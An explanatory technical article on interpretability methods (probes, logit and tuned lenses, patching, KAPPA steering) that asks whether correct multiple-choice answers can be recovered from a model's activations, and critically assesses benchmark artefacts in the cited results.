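# Correct multiple-choice answers that can be read from a language model's activations when its output is wrong

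## How a model answers a multiple-choice question and how its activations are read

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions because the answers are easy to mark. They take the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer and compare it with an answer key. The model computes these probabilities in many steps, and anyone who has its weights can inspect the intermediate results, called activations. In some cases, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input picks the correct option when the model outputs a wrong one. Whether the model "had" the answer in such a case, and where it lost it, depends on how the model produces the letter and what each method of reading activations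 can detect.

### From the prompt to the letter

Consider the following prompt, in the format that Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use for their experiments:

```
Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
Options:
(A) Jupiter
(B) Mars
(C) Mercury
(D) Venus
Answer: (
```

The correct answer is C, because Mercury circles the Sun in about 88 days. Jupiter has the shortest day of the four, which makes A a natural mistake. Suppose the model outputs A.

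The calculation begins when a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens and the model replaces each token with a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of ordinary size. Every layer has two parts: an attention module, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network. Each part computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them:

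$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. The notation comes from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks from within, and omits the rescaling step (layer normalisation) that precedes each part. By this recursion, the vector at any position after the last layer $L$ equals the original embedding plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added. This running sum is the residual stream, and many papers call the same vector the hidden state. The account goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which developed it on toy models of at most two layers without MLPs. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel that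 does no processing of its own and keeps what each layer adds unless a later layer deletes it.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one token to another. An attention module consists of many heads that work in parallel. For the token at position $t$, a head computes a query vector $q_t$ and compares it with a key vector $k_s$ for the token itself and each earlier one. From the comparison it derives weights that sum to one, and it adds a weighted mixture of what it finds at those positions:

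$$\alpha_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, W_V h_s$$

The weights $\alpha$ determine which positions the head reads from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. A head can therefore attend to the right option and still copy information that does not help the model produce the right letter. MLPs process each position separately, and Barez and colleagues attribute much of fact retrieval to them. In the example, MLPs at the token "Mercury" might add the information that this planet has a short year to the stream, and a head at a later position might copy it to that position.

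Since the sum runs only over $s \le t$, no position receives information from later text. The vector at the end of "(A) Jupiter" therefore cannot contain a comparison with Mercury, which is a later option. The model can first compare all four options at the line break after "(D) Venus". It predicts the letter from the last token of the prompt, called the answer position, which here is the opening bracket after "Answer:".

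At that position, the final output layer multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called its logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. For a multiple-choice question, only the logits of the four option tokens are compared. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, take the option with the highest logit as the model's answer. They also check that each label is a single token, since a two-token label would have no single logit to compare. "The model chose A" therefore means that A had a higher logit than B, C and D, even if a token outside these four had a higher logit than A.

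Between any two letters the outcome turns on one direction in the vector space. If $w_A$ and $w_C$ are the rows of $W_U$ for the two letters, then, apart from a constant that some models add,

$$z_C - z_A = (w_C - w_A) \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_L)$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the last normalisation. The model prefers C exactly when this number is positive. Its vector has hundreds of other dimensions, in large models tens of thousands, that can carry information about Mercury without affecting the sum. Elhage and colleagues observe that the unembedding interacts mostly with a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions and leaves most of the rest free for layers to store things in. This is what makes it possible, in plain geometric terms, for an activation to contain the right answer while the output is wrong.

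### Linear probes and their three targets

A linear probe is a classifier that looks for such information along whatever directions suit it best. Researchers run the model on many questions, store the activation vector at one layer and one position for each, and fit a weight matrix and a bias so as to predict some label. For four options the probe takes the form

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b), \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{4 \times d},\; b \in \mathbb{R}^4$$

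and its answer is the option with the highest value. The model's own weights stay fixed. Accuracy on questions that played no part in the fitting measures how well a linear function can recover the label from the vector.

A second design scores each option separately. Wong and colleagues take the vector $r_X$ at the line break after option $X$ and compute $\sigma(w \cdot r_X + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe's answer is the option with the highest score. The weights are the same for all four options, so the probe applies the same test after Jupiter as after Mercury and cannot rely on the letter C as such. Because options from one question are correlated, Wong and colleagues put all four together in either the training data or the test data.

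What a probe's success means depends on its label, and the literature uses three that are easy to confuse. The first is the correct option according to the answer key. A probe for this label is a knowledge probe, and in the example it should give C. The second is the option that the model itself outputs, so that a prediction probe should give A. The third is whether the model's answer will turn out to be right, and the proper result here is simply "wrong". Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, pursue this last target: they train classifiers on a model's internal states to predict whether the answer it generates is correct, and use the answer key only to make the labels. (Their classifiers are random forests, which combine many decision trees and are not linear.)

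Of these, only the knowledge probe can recover Mercury. A perfect prediction probe repeats the model's mistake. A perfect error detector rules out A but leaves three other options, so it would identify the answer only if the question had two options. The knowledge-prediction gap is the difference between a knowledge probe's answer and the model's.

The labels are easy to mix up because the correct option and the model's choice are the same on every question the model gets right. Wong and colleagues describe the target of their per-option probe as the correct option in one place and as the option the model will select in another. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. A prediction probe that always matches the model's choice then scores 90% against the answer key without correcting any of the model's errors. On the 100 questions the model got wrong, this probe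 scores zero, blind guessing scores about 25%, and a probe that avoided the model's choice and guessed among the other three options would score about 33%. Overall accuracy doesn't show these differences, so evidence for a recoverable answer has to come from the questions the model got wrong.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe needs labelled examples. The logit lens needs none, because it uses the classifier that the model already contains. It takes the vector at the answer position after an intermediate layer, skips all the layers that remain, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly:

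$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal do this after each layer and compare the entries for A, B, C and D, which gives a ranking of the options at every layer. If C ranks first at a layer, this suggests that the answer was present there in a form close to the one the output requires.

The lens can be wrong because the output layer works on final states, and an intermediate state need not be close to the final one or have the same format. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, separate two sources of error. The first is that the true output depends on $h_\ell$ plus the sum of all later updates, and the lens sets this sum to zero. If later layers add roughly the same amount on every prompt, the model can come to depend on it as a constant, which the lens leaves out. If that constant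 favours C over A, the lens will show a lead for A in the middle of the network that has nothing to do with planets. The second, which they call representational drift, is that a middle layer may express a feature along a different direction from the final layer. They found that the lens failed to produce plausible tokens for some model families, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

Their correction, the tuned lens, inserts a learned translation before the output layer:

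$$z^{(\ell)}_{\text{tuned}} = W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and constant $b_\ell$. The matrix accounts for the drift, and the constant accounts for the average of the missing updates. Belrose and colleagues fit both on ordinary text to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the translated prediction and the model's own final distribution over tokens. They train the translator without correct answers, which they consider an advantage because it removes the incentive to learn more than the model has learned.

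The tuned lens has a drawback for studying wrong answers. It is trained to predict the model's final output, which makes it closer to a prediction probe than to a knowledge probe. If the model often favours C in its middle layers but ends on A, training pushes the translators at those layers towards predicting A. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that the learned transformation may obscure intermediate steps and yield predictions that resemble the final output. When the model answers A, a tuned-lens reading of C at some layer is therefore rather strong evidence that the state there favoured C, while the absence of such a reading is weak evidence that it did not.

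With either lens, the correct letter can lead at some layer by chance. Some letter always leads, even when the logits carry no information about the question, so with four letters the correct one will lead at a given layer about a quarter of the time by luck. Over five layers with independent readings, the chance that it leads at least once is $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the exact figure for a real model will differ. A report that the correct letter led at some layer therefore needs a comparison with how often each wrong letter led at some layer.

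### Four points at which the answer can be lost

With these instruments in hand, the wrong A in the planet question admits of four explanations.

The model may never have retrieved or computed the answer. Perhaps its weights do not hold the length of Mercury's year, or the wording of the question did not prompt the model to retrieve it. In that case, there is no correct answer to recover from the activations, and reading them could at most reveal the same error that led the model to choose Jupiter.

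The model may also have settled on Mercury but attached the wrong letter to it. Multiple choice requires the model to match its answer to a letter, a step called symbol binding, because the letter stands for the planet only in this prompt. Some researchers hold that models first choose an option and then convert it into a letter. If so, binding can fail even when the model has chosen the right option.

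A third possibility is a late-layer override, in which the stream at the answer position favours C at some depth, but later layers shift it towards A enough to reverse the order. For example, if $z_C - z_A$ is $+1.5$ after layer 20 of 32 and the last twelve layers together contribute $-2$, the final difference is $-0.5$ and the model answers A.

Finally, the model may have a letter or position prior, which is a preference for A or for the first place in the list regardless of which option is there. If the content of the options contributes $+0.8$ to C's score relative to A's and the preference for A contributes $-1.2$, the model wrongly answers A even though everything it computed about planets was right.

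The explanations lead to different expectations for a probe at the line break after each option, for a probe at the answer position, and for the order of the letters in intermediate layers:

| What went wrong | Probe at the end of each option | Probe at the answer position | Letters in intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer never retrieved or computed | Mercury scores no higher than its rivals | No better than guessing, or agrees with the model on A | No consistent lead for C at any depth |
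| Right content, wrong letter | Mercury scores highest | Finds the third place in the list, while a probe for the output letter gives A | C need never lead |
| Late override | Mercury scores highest | Gives C in middle layers; the signal may last to the end or fade | C leads, then A overtakes it |
| Letter or position prior | Mercury scores highest | Gives C if the probe can offset the prior | Depends on the layer at which the prior enters |

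The first column of results separates a missing answer from the other three cases but does not tell those three apart. A negative result in that column may not mean that the model never finds the answer. The probe after "(C) Mercury" reads a vector that contains no information from option D, so the answer to a question such as "which of these numbers is the largest?" may not exist at that point, even though the model works it out two lines later.

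An ordinary prompt always labels the third option C, so the four-way probe in the second row scores equally well whether it reads an option's position in the list or its letter. Wong and colleagues separate the two by reassigning the letters at random while keeping the texts in the same order. They then test the same probe twice, once against the position of the correct text and once against its new letter.

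An override and a prior can look the same through a lens, because a prior that enters the stream in late layers also turns a lead for C into a lead for A. They differ in whether they depend on the content of the options. If Mercury is moved to A and Jupiter to C, a pure preference for A now produces the correct answer, whereas late layers that favour Jupiter will now favour C. A prior is also the easiest case for a knowledge probe, because the probe's bias terms $b$ can subtract a constant advantage for A. The probe can then be more accurate than the model without finding anything that the model's own logits did not already contain.

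### Patching, ablation and the use of information

Probes and lenses observe. To learn what an activation causes, researchers have to change it and let the rest of the calculation run on.

Activation patching does this with two prompts. Take a model that answers the planet question correctly with C and that also correctly answers A when "year" becomes "day". The prompts differ in one word, so their positions line up. The researcher runs the first prompt, the clean one, and stores its activations, then runs the second, the corrupted one, and replaces a chosen vector with its stored counterpart: for instance, the residual stream at layer 15 at the line break after the last option. If the logit for C rises, that vector carries something that bears on the choice. Wong and colleagues express the effect as a fraction of the distance between the two runs, with $\ell$ standing for the logit of the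 clean answer:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

If the logit is 9 in the clean run, 5 in the corrupted run and 8 after the patch, the value is 0.75, meaning the patch has restored three quarters of the difference. A narrower version of the patch changes the activations only along a probe direction $w$ of unit length. It replaces $w \cdot r$, the component of the vector $r$ along $w$, with its value from the clean run and leaves the rest of the corrupted run's vector unchanged.

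Patching requires a clean prompt on which the model behaves as desired, so it mostly explains how the model reaches correct answers. Testing whether the same components fail when the model answers incorrectly requires a separate experiment on those failures.

Ablation means removing a component, such as an attention head, by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and then measuring how the model behaves. The average is often safer because later layers may depend on a constant contribution from the component, as the trouble with the logit lens showed, and a zero removes that too. Ablation is usually used to show that a component is necessary, because performance drops without it. But if a late component overrides the correct answer by pushing C below A, removing it should bring C back.

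One can ablate a single direction too. Amnesic probing subtracts from a vector whatever a probe has found in it,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and checks whether the behaviour of the model changes. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into an unchanged output, since the model may hold the same information a second time elsewhere. A changed output is not conclusive either, because the subtraction may have damaged other information that shares the direction.

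These interventions matter because a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. A vector may hold remnants of earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can decode them just as easily. Since the probe is trained on the answer key, it may even compute the answer from other information in the vector when the answer itself isn't represented there. High accuracy for a knowledge probe at layer 20 therefore shows only that a linear function of that vector predicts the correct option.

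When the model answers wrongly, "not used" can mean two things. The signal for Mercury may have no effect, in which case removing it leaves the logit for C unchanged. Or the signal may have raised the logit for C but been outweighed by a stronger effect, as in the numerical examples of an override and a prior above. Removing it should then make C fall further behind. The probe can be equally accurate in both cases. Strengthening the signal until the model outputs C doesn't distinguish them, because a large enough push along $w$ can raise C simply by overlapping with $w_C - w_A$, even if the model doesn't use that direction without the push.

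## Probes that answer benchmarks better than the model they read

Researchers can look for answers that a model holds but fails to give by training a knowledge probe on a benchmark and comparing its accuracy with the model's own. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, did this for eleven benchmarks and called the difference the knowledge-prediction gap. Their probe beat the model by about 20 points or more on some benchmarks and had no advantage on others. They conclude that many errors arise because models fail to use knowledge they encode. But the probe could get the same results if it had learned something about the benchmarks that the models were never taught.

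### Two probes on eleven benchmarks

The two main models are the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt ends with an answer prefix such as "The correct answer is (". Park and colleagues train a knowledge probe and a prediction probe after every layer, on the residual stream at the last token of this prefix. They choose the layer using validation questions and report accuracy on separate test questions, so picking the best layer does not inflate the result.

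The benchmarks cover three areas: reasoning, knowledge, and truthfulness and bias. The reasoning benchmarks include GSM8k, which contains school mathematics problems, and two collections of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), one algorithmic and one linguistic. The knowledge benchmarks include MMLU exam questions in three subject areas, school science questions from ARC-Challenge and biomedical questions from PubMedQA. The truthfulness and bias benchmarks include two parts of BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used to test whether models repeat human falsehoods. All questions have three or four options. When a TruthfulQA or BBH question originally had more, Park and colleagues kept the correct option and drew three wrong ones at random.

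To reduce the effect of letter and position priors, Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats for each benchmark and kept the one under which the model spread its answers most evenly over the options. They also presented each question in several option orders, so that the correct answer appeared equally often in each position. If some orders of a question were in the training data and others in the test data, a probe could memorise which text is right. They do not state whether they kept all orders of a question in the same split, but they appear to have done so. The number of items in every split is a multiple of eight for four-option benchmarks and of six for three-option benchmarks, as expected if each question came in eight or six orders that stayed together. The 2,208 test items for TruthfulQA would then be 276 different questions.

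Besides accuracy, the paper uses two measures of the gap. With $p_K$ for the probabilities that the knowledge probe assigns to the options of a question $x$ and $p_M$ for the model's, they are

$$\mathrm{AGR}(x) = \mathbb{1}\!\left[\arg\max_i p_K(x)_i = \arg\max_i p_M(x)_i\right], \qquad \mathrm{KLD}(x) = \sum_i p_M(x)_i \log \frac{p_M(x)_i}{p_K(x)_i}$$

Agreement is the share of questions on which the probe and the model pick the same option. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also depends on their confidence, which makes it a poor guide to lost answers. If the model gives C a probability of 0.99 and the probe gives it 0.6, with the rest spread evenly over two other options, both choose C but the divergence is still about 0.46. For Qwen on ARC-Challenge, probe and model agree on 98.5% of questions, with a divergence of 0.55. On MMLU Social Sciences, they agree on 95.9%, with a divergence of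 0.72. On the algorithmic BBH puzzles, they agree on only 69.6%, yet the divergence is slightly lower, at 0.70.

The gains in accuracy differ sharply between benchmarks. The knowledge probe gains 21.3 points over Qwen and 19.6 over Llama on TruthfulQA, and 9.3 and 29.3 points on BBQ-Age. It gains 0.2 points over each model on MMLU STEM, and 0.0 and 0.2 on ARC-Challenge. Gains on the reasoning benchmarks range from 2.5 to 5.5 points. The probe is slightly worse than the model in two of the 22 comparisons. The procedure was the same throughout, so having an answer key is evidently not enough for a linear classifier to beat a model.

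### How many errors the probe recovers

A gain in accuracy is a net figure. The probe may correct many of the model's errors and spoil many of its correct answers, and the gain shows only the difference. Park and colleagues do not report the two numbers separately, but their accuracy and agreement figures together put limits on them. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $p$ the probe's and $g$ the agreement, all in percent. Let $r$ be the share of all questions that the model gets wrong and the probe right (recovered), and $s$ the share that the model gets right and the probe wrong (spoiled). Then

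$$p - a = r - s, \qquad r + s \le 100 - g$$

The inequality holds because probe and model disagree on every recovered and every spoiled question, and may also disagree where both are wrong. Adding the two lines, and noting that $s$ cannot be negative, gives

$$p - a \;\le\; r \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(100 - g) + (p - a)\big]$$

For Qwen on TruthfulQA, $a$ is 58.8, $p$ is 80.1 and $g$ is 61.8, so $r$ lies between 21.3 and 29.75. The four possible outcomes then have these shares, in percent of all questions:

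| Qwen on TruthfulQA | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 50.35 to 58.8 | 0 to 8.45 | 58.8 |
| Model wrong | 21.3 to 29.75 | 11.45 to 19.9 | 41.2 |
| Total | 80.1 | 19.9 | 100 |

The probe therefore recovers between 52 and 72% of the model's errors. It reaches the lower figure if it spoils no correct answer, and the upper one if probe and model never pick two different wrong options. The same algebra gives a very different picture elsewhere:

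| Benchmark | Model | Model accuracy | Probe accuracy | Agreement | Share of errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 58.8 | 80.1 | 61.8 | 52–72% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 56.7 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 45–66% |
| BBQ-Age | Qwen | 83.2 | 92.5 | 84.0 | 55–75% |
| BBQ-Age | Llama | 59.9 | 89.1 | 59.2 | 75–87% |
| GSM8k | Qwen | 47.8 | 50.3 | 60.3 | 5–40% |
| GSM8k | Llama | 32.6 | 36.6 | 53.7 | 6–37% |
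| MMLU STEM | Qwen | 65.2 | 65.4 | 89.7 | 1–15% |
| MMLU STEM | Llama | 54.7 | 54.9 | 91.1 | 0–10% |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen | 90.9 | 90.9 | 98.5 | 0–8% |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama | 85.0 | 85.2 | 98.0 | 1–7% |

(For Llama on BBQ-Age a second floor applies. Questions that both get right count as agreement, so $p - r$ cannot exceed $g$, and $r$ is at least 29.9.)

Guessing among the options the model did not choose would recover a third of its errors on questions with four options and half on questions with three. On TruthfulQA and BBQ-Age, even the lower limits on the share of errors the probe recovers exceed these rates. On MMLU STEM and ARC-Challenge, the upper limits fall far below them because the probe mostly repeats the model's mistakes, as one would expect if the correct answer were missing from the activations.

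Low agreement between a model and its probe does not mean that the probe is much more accurate. Qwen and its probe agree about as rarely on GSM8k as on TruthfulQA, but on GSM8k the probe is only 2.5 points more accurate than the model and may lose almost as many correct answers as it gains. Qwen solves 91.6% of GSM8k problems when it answers in free form, but at the answer position of a multiple-choice prompt it has probably not done most of the calculation yet, so the probe would have no result to read.

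### The angle between the two subspaces

Park and colleagues offer a geometric account of the gap. A probe for $k$ options has $k$ weight vectors. Subtracting their mean from each changes every option's score by the same amount and leaves the probe's choice as it was. What remains spans a subspace of at most $k - 1$ dimensions, in a residual stream of about 4,000. The knowledge probe defines a knowledge subspace in this way and the prediction probe a prediction subspace. To compare them, Park and colleagues take matrices $Q_K$ and $Q_P$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace, and compute the principal angles

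$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i\!\left(Q_K^\top Q_P\right)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and an angle of 90° means that a direction in one is perpendicular to the whole of the other. On TruthfulQA, GSM8k and the algorithmic BBH puzzles, the average angle is about 60 to 80 degrees in early and middle layers and rises to nearly 90 in late ones. Two random subspaces of the same size average 88.7 degrees.

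So in late layers the two probes have almost unrelated directions, but they may still read related information. If two coordinates of the residual stream always had the same value, a probe that read only the first and a probe that read only the second would have perpendicular directions but always give the same answers. A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), accounts for this by comparing how the two subspaces arrange the same examples. It gave values of 0.4 to 0.8 at the layers in question, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. In the slides for their conference talk, Park and colleagues also report that the two probes' scores correlate at 0.61 to 0.68 on benchmarks with a large gap and at 0.97 to 0.99 on those with a small one.

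Across eight benchmarks, the average angle between the knowledge probe and the prediction probe rises with the gap, measured as the share of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model disagree. The rank correlation is 0.976 for Llama (p = 0.001) and 0.619 for Qwen, which is not significant with eight points (p = 0.106). The slides call the near-perpendicular arrangement the "structural driver" of the gap, but a correlation can't establish that the angle causes the gap. Much of the correlation may also result from how the two quantities are measured. The prediction probe reproduces the model's choice on most questions, often more than 90%, so the knowledge probe disagrees with the model about as often as it disagrees with the prediction probe. Two probes that often disagree must have different weights, and the angle is another measure of that difference. It doesn't explain why the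 knowledge probe, which is trained on the answer key, departs from the model's choices on TruthfulQA but hardly at all on MMLU STEM.

### KAPPA: moving the model towards the probe's answer

If the model holds the answer along one set of directions and reads its choice from another, copying the information across should correct its errors. Park and colleagues do this with a method called KAPPA. It changes the residual stream at the answer position, and at every token generated after it, so that the prediction probe's scores match those of the knowledge probe. Among all changes that achieve this, it picks the smallest. With $z_K = W_K h + b_K$ for the knowledge probe's scores and $z_P = W_P h + b_P$ for the prediction probe's, the problem is

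$$\min_{h'} \lVert h' - h \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W_P h' + b_P = z_K$$

The Lagrangian adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$ for each option:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h' - h \rVert^2 + \lambda^\top \left(W_P h' + b_P - z_K\right)$$

Setting its gradient with respect to $h'$ to zero gives $h' = h - \tfrac{1}{2} W_P^\top \lambda$, so any change must lie in the span of the prediction probe's weight vectors. Inserting this into the constraint gives $\lambda = 2\,(W_P W_P^\top)^{-1}(z_P - z_K)$, and hence

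$$h' = h + W_P^\top \left(W_P W_P^\top\right)^{-1} \left(z_K - z_P\right)$$

The inverse exists if no weight vector is a linear combination of the others. The planet question can be reduced to options A and C, with a single prediction direction of length one. If the prediction probe scores C two points below A and the knowledge probe scores C one point above A, KAPPA moves the activation vector three units along that direction.

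In their experiments, Park and colleagues use a stronger version that replaces the target $z_K$ with $\alpha z_K$, where $\alpha = 30$ when they change one layer and $\alpha = 10$ when they change three or six. In the example, a factor of 30 puts the target at 30 and increases the movement to 32 units. This is still the smallest change that reaches the target, but the target is now far beyond the value the knowledge probe computed. Increasing $\alpha$ to 80 raised accuracy on TruthfulQA further on all six models they tried.

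They compare KAPPA with two other ways of changing a model's output without retraining it. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a form of steering: it adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, here the average difference between activations for prompts completed with the correct letter and with a random wrong one. DoLa contrasts the logits of different layers to amplify factual signals, and needs labelled data only for choosing which layers to contrast. Accuracies are in percent:

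| Benchmark | Model | Unchanged | DoLa | CAA | KAPPA, six layers | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 58.8 | 58.5 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 56.7 | 55.6 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| BBQ-Age | Qwen | 83.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
| BBQ-Age | Llama | 59.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| BBH-Algorithmic | Qwen | 51.0 | 50.4 | 51.2 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
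| BBH-Algorithmic | Llama | 45.1 | 42.4 | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 |

KAPPA gives the highest accuracy of the three methods in every row. On TruthfulQA it closes 86% of the accuracy gap between the model and the probe for Llama, but only 25% for Qwen. The comparison with CAA and DoLa is uneven because KAPPA runs a classifier, trained on the answer key, on each question and pushes the model towards the classifier's answer. CAA adds the same vector for every question, so it cannot push the model towards C on one question and A on the next, and DoLa uses no trained classifier.

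KAPPA's success is weak evidence of what the model knew, because KAPPA would steer towards any answer that $z_K$ contained, right or wrong. Its accuracy should therefore follow the probe's, as it did for Qwen3 14B on GSM8k. The knowledge probe scored 56.6% there, below the model's own 63.5%. Applying KAPPA at one layer raised agreement with the probe from 63.5% to 73.8% and lowered accuracy to 53.0%. KAPPA does show that later layers respond to the prediction directions. Whether the better answers on TruthfulQA and BBQ came from the model depends on how the probe produced them.

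### What the answer keys could have taught the probe

In BBQ, about half of the questions do not give enough information to choose between two people, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama picks this option on 13% of questions in one of the two BBQ sets and 27% in the other, while its knowledge probes pick it on 38 to 51%. Averaged over both sets, the probes pick "undetermined" 24.5 points more often than Llama does and are about 20 points more accurate, so this shift is large enough to account for the whole gain. Park and colleagues suggest that models override what they encode because they favour definite answers. However, a trained probe can learn from thousands of labelled examples that "undetermined" is often right.

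That regularity cannot fully explain the result. A rule that always chose "undetermined" would score about 50%, less than Llama's 59.9% on BBQ-Age and far less than the probe's 89.1%. The probe must also detect, in most cases, whether the passage settles the question, and it can get this information only from the activations. The regularity does not guarantee a gain either, since Qwen's probe gains only 0.7 points on BBQ-Religion. The most plausible explanation for BBQ-Age is that Llama's activations indicate whether the evidence is sufficient, and that the probe learned from the answer key how much evidence to require before naming a person. If so, the result is not simply knowledge the model already had, because Llama never applied that threshold.

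TruthfulQA also has regularities, some of which can help identify the correct answer without the question. The benchmark's makers wrote many of the wrong answers as paraphrases of one another, to cover the ways a model might phrase a falsehood. In an invented item on swallowed chewing gum, three options might be differently worded claims that it stays in the stomach for years, and the fourth a claim that it passes through. A reader who knows that only one option is correct can pick the fourth without knowing about digestion. TurnTrout (2025), the pen name of the researcher Alex Turner, calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. Park and colleagues drew their wrong options from a version with several wrong options per question, so paraphrases could appear together in their prompts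 too.

The benchmark's makers responded with a version that has one correct and one incorrect option per question. It removes the paraphrases but leaves other clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone, and it reached 83% on this version. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a logistic regression on six features of an answer's wording: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average token length and its variety of words. The regression separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Negation contributed most. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers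 open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly because a denial is often the honest reply to a question about a misconception, but a classifier can still exploit the difference.

Classifiers trained on the representations of at least some models do exploit such clues. Namjoo and colleagues encoded TruthfulQA answers with several frozen language models, trained a linear classifier on each model's vectors, and tested it on 131 new questions with the clues reversed, so that the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length. With vectors from Llama 3.2 3B, the classifier chose the true answer in only 26.7% of cases, against 50% for guessing, though it reached 63.4% on questions with natural wording. With vectors from Qwen 2.5 3B, it stayed above chance on the reversed set, at 58.8%. These classifiers read one answer at a time without the question, whereas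 the probes of Park and colleagues read a state that can depend on the question and all the options, so the result suggests that those probes might exploit similar clues but doesn't show that they do.

Models that have not trained on the benchmark appear to make little use of the paraphrases. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) compared scores on the two versions and found that nearly all capable models did better with two options. If the extra paraphrases had helped them to eliminate options, they should have done better on the longer list. Chandak and colleagues likewise caution that a model that sees both question and options does not necessarily use an available shortcut. This supports using the benchmark to test models, but it makes the gap between probe and model harder to interpret. The knowledge probe was trained on 2,208 TruthfulQA prompts with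 the answer key, while the model answered without such training. If the probe used the clues and the model did not, the probe would score much higher even on questions to which the model had no answer.

This would also fit the contrast with MMLU. The options-only classifier of Chandak and colleagues reached 39% there, against a chance rate of 25%. MMLU therefore has usable clues too, but a classifier that followed them would do worse than Qwen or Llama, which score between 55 and 79% on its three subject areas. On TruthfulQA, classifiers that never see the question score above the 57 to 59% that these models reach on four options, although the formats differ too much for exact comparison. The probe's gain is thus larger on the benchmark with stronger clues. However, the small gain on MMLU could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the models lack the answers to the questions they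 get wrong.

On TruthfulQA, probe accuracy rises from 78.7% for Qwen3 4B to 85.8% for the 14B model and about 89% for the 32B model. This is some evidence that the probes read real knowledge, because the clues in the wording are the same for all three models and a probe that used only those clues should improve little. But larger models may represent paraphrase and negation more clearly, which would also help a probe that relied on them. Training the same probe on prompts without the question would measure how much of its accuracy comes from the options, but Park and colleagues don't report doing this.

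### Transfer, letter directions and free-form answers

Park and colleagues present three results as evidence that KAPPA acts on something more general than the answers to one benchmark. They applied KAPPA to one dataset using the two probes from another. Most combinations helped little, which they interpret as a sign that different tasks have different subspaces. A single direction for "this option is correct" that worked on every task would have transferred better. Some related tasks did share something, since probes from the linguistic BBH puzzles raised agreement on GSM8k by 4.81 points and probes from TruthfulQA raised it on BBQ-Age by 5.72.

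The BBH transfers suggest a skill shared across tasks. When probes trained on GSM8k or the algorithmic puzzles were applied to the linguistic set, they mainly improved results on its logical tasks, such as working out dates, and did not improve film recommendations. Clues in the wording are hard to reconcile with this pattern. The transfer from TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age is more ambiguous because both benchmarks reward caution. A probe that had learned on TruthfulQA to favour denials and hedges might favour "undetermined" on BBQ without using any information about the people in the question.

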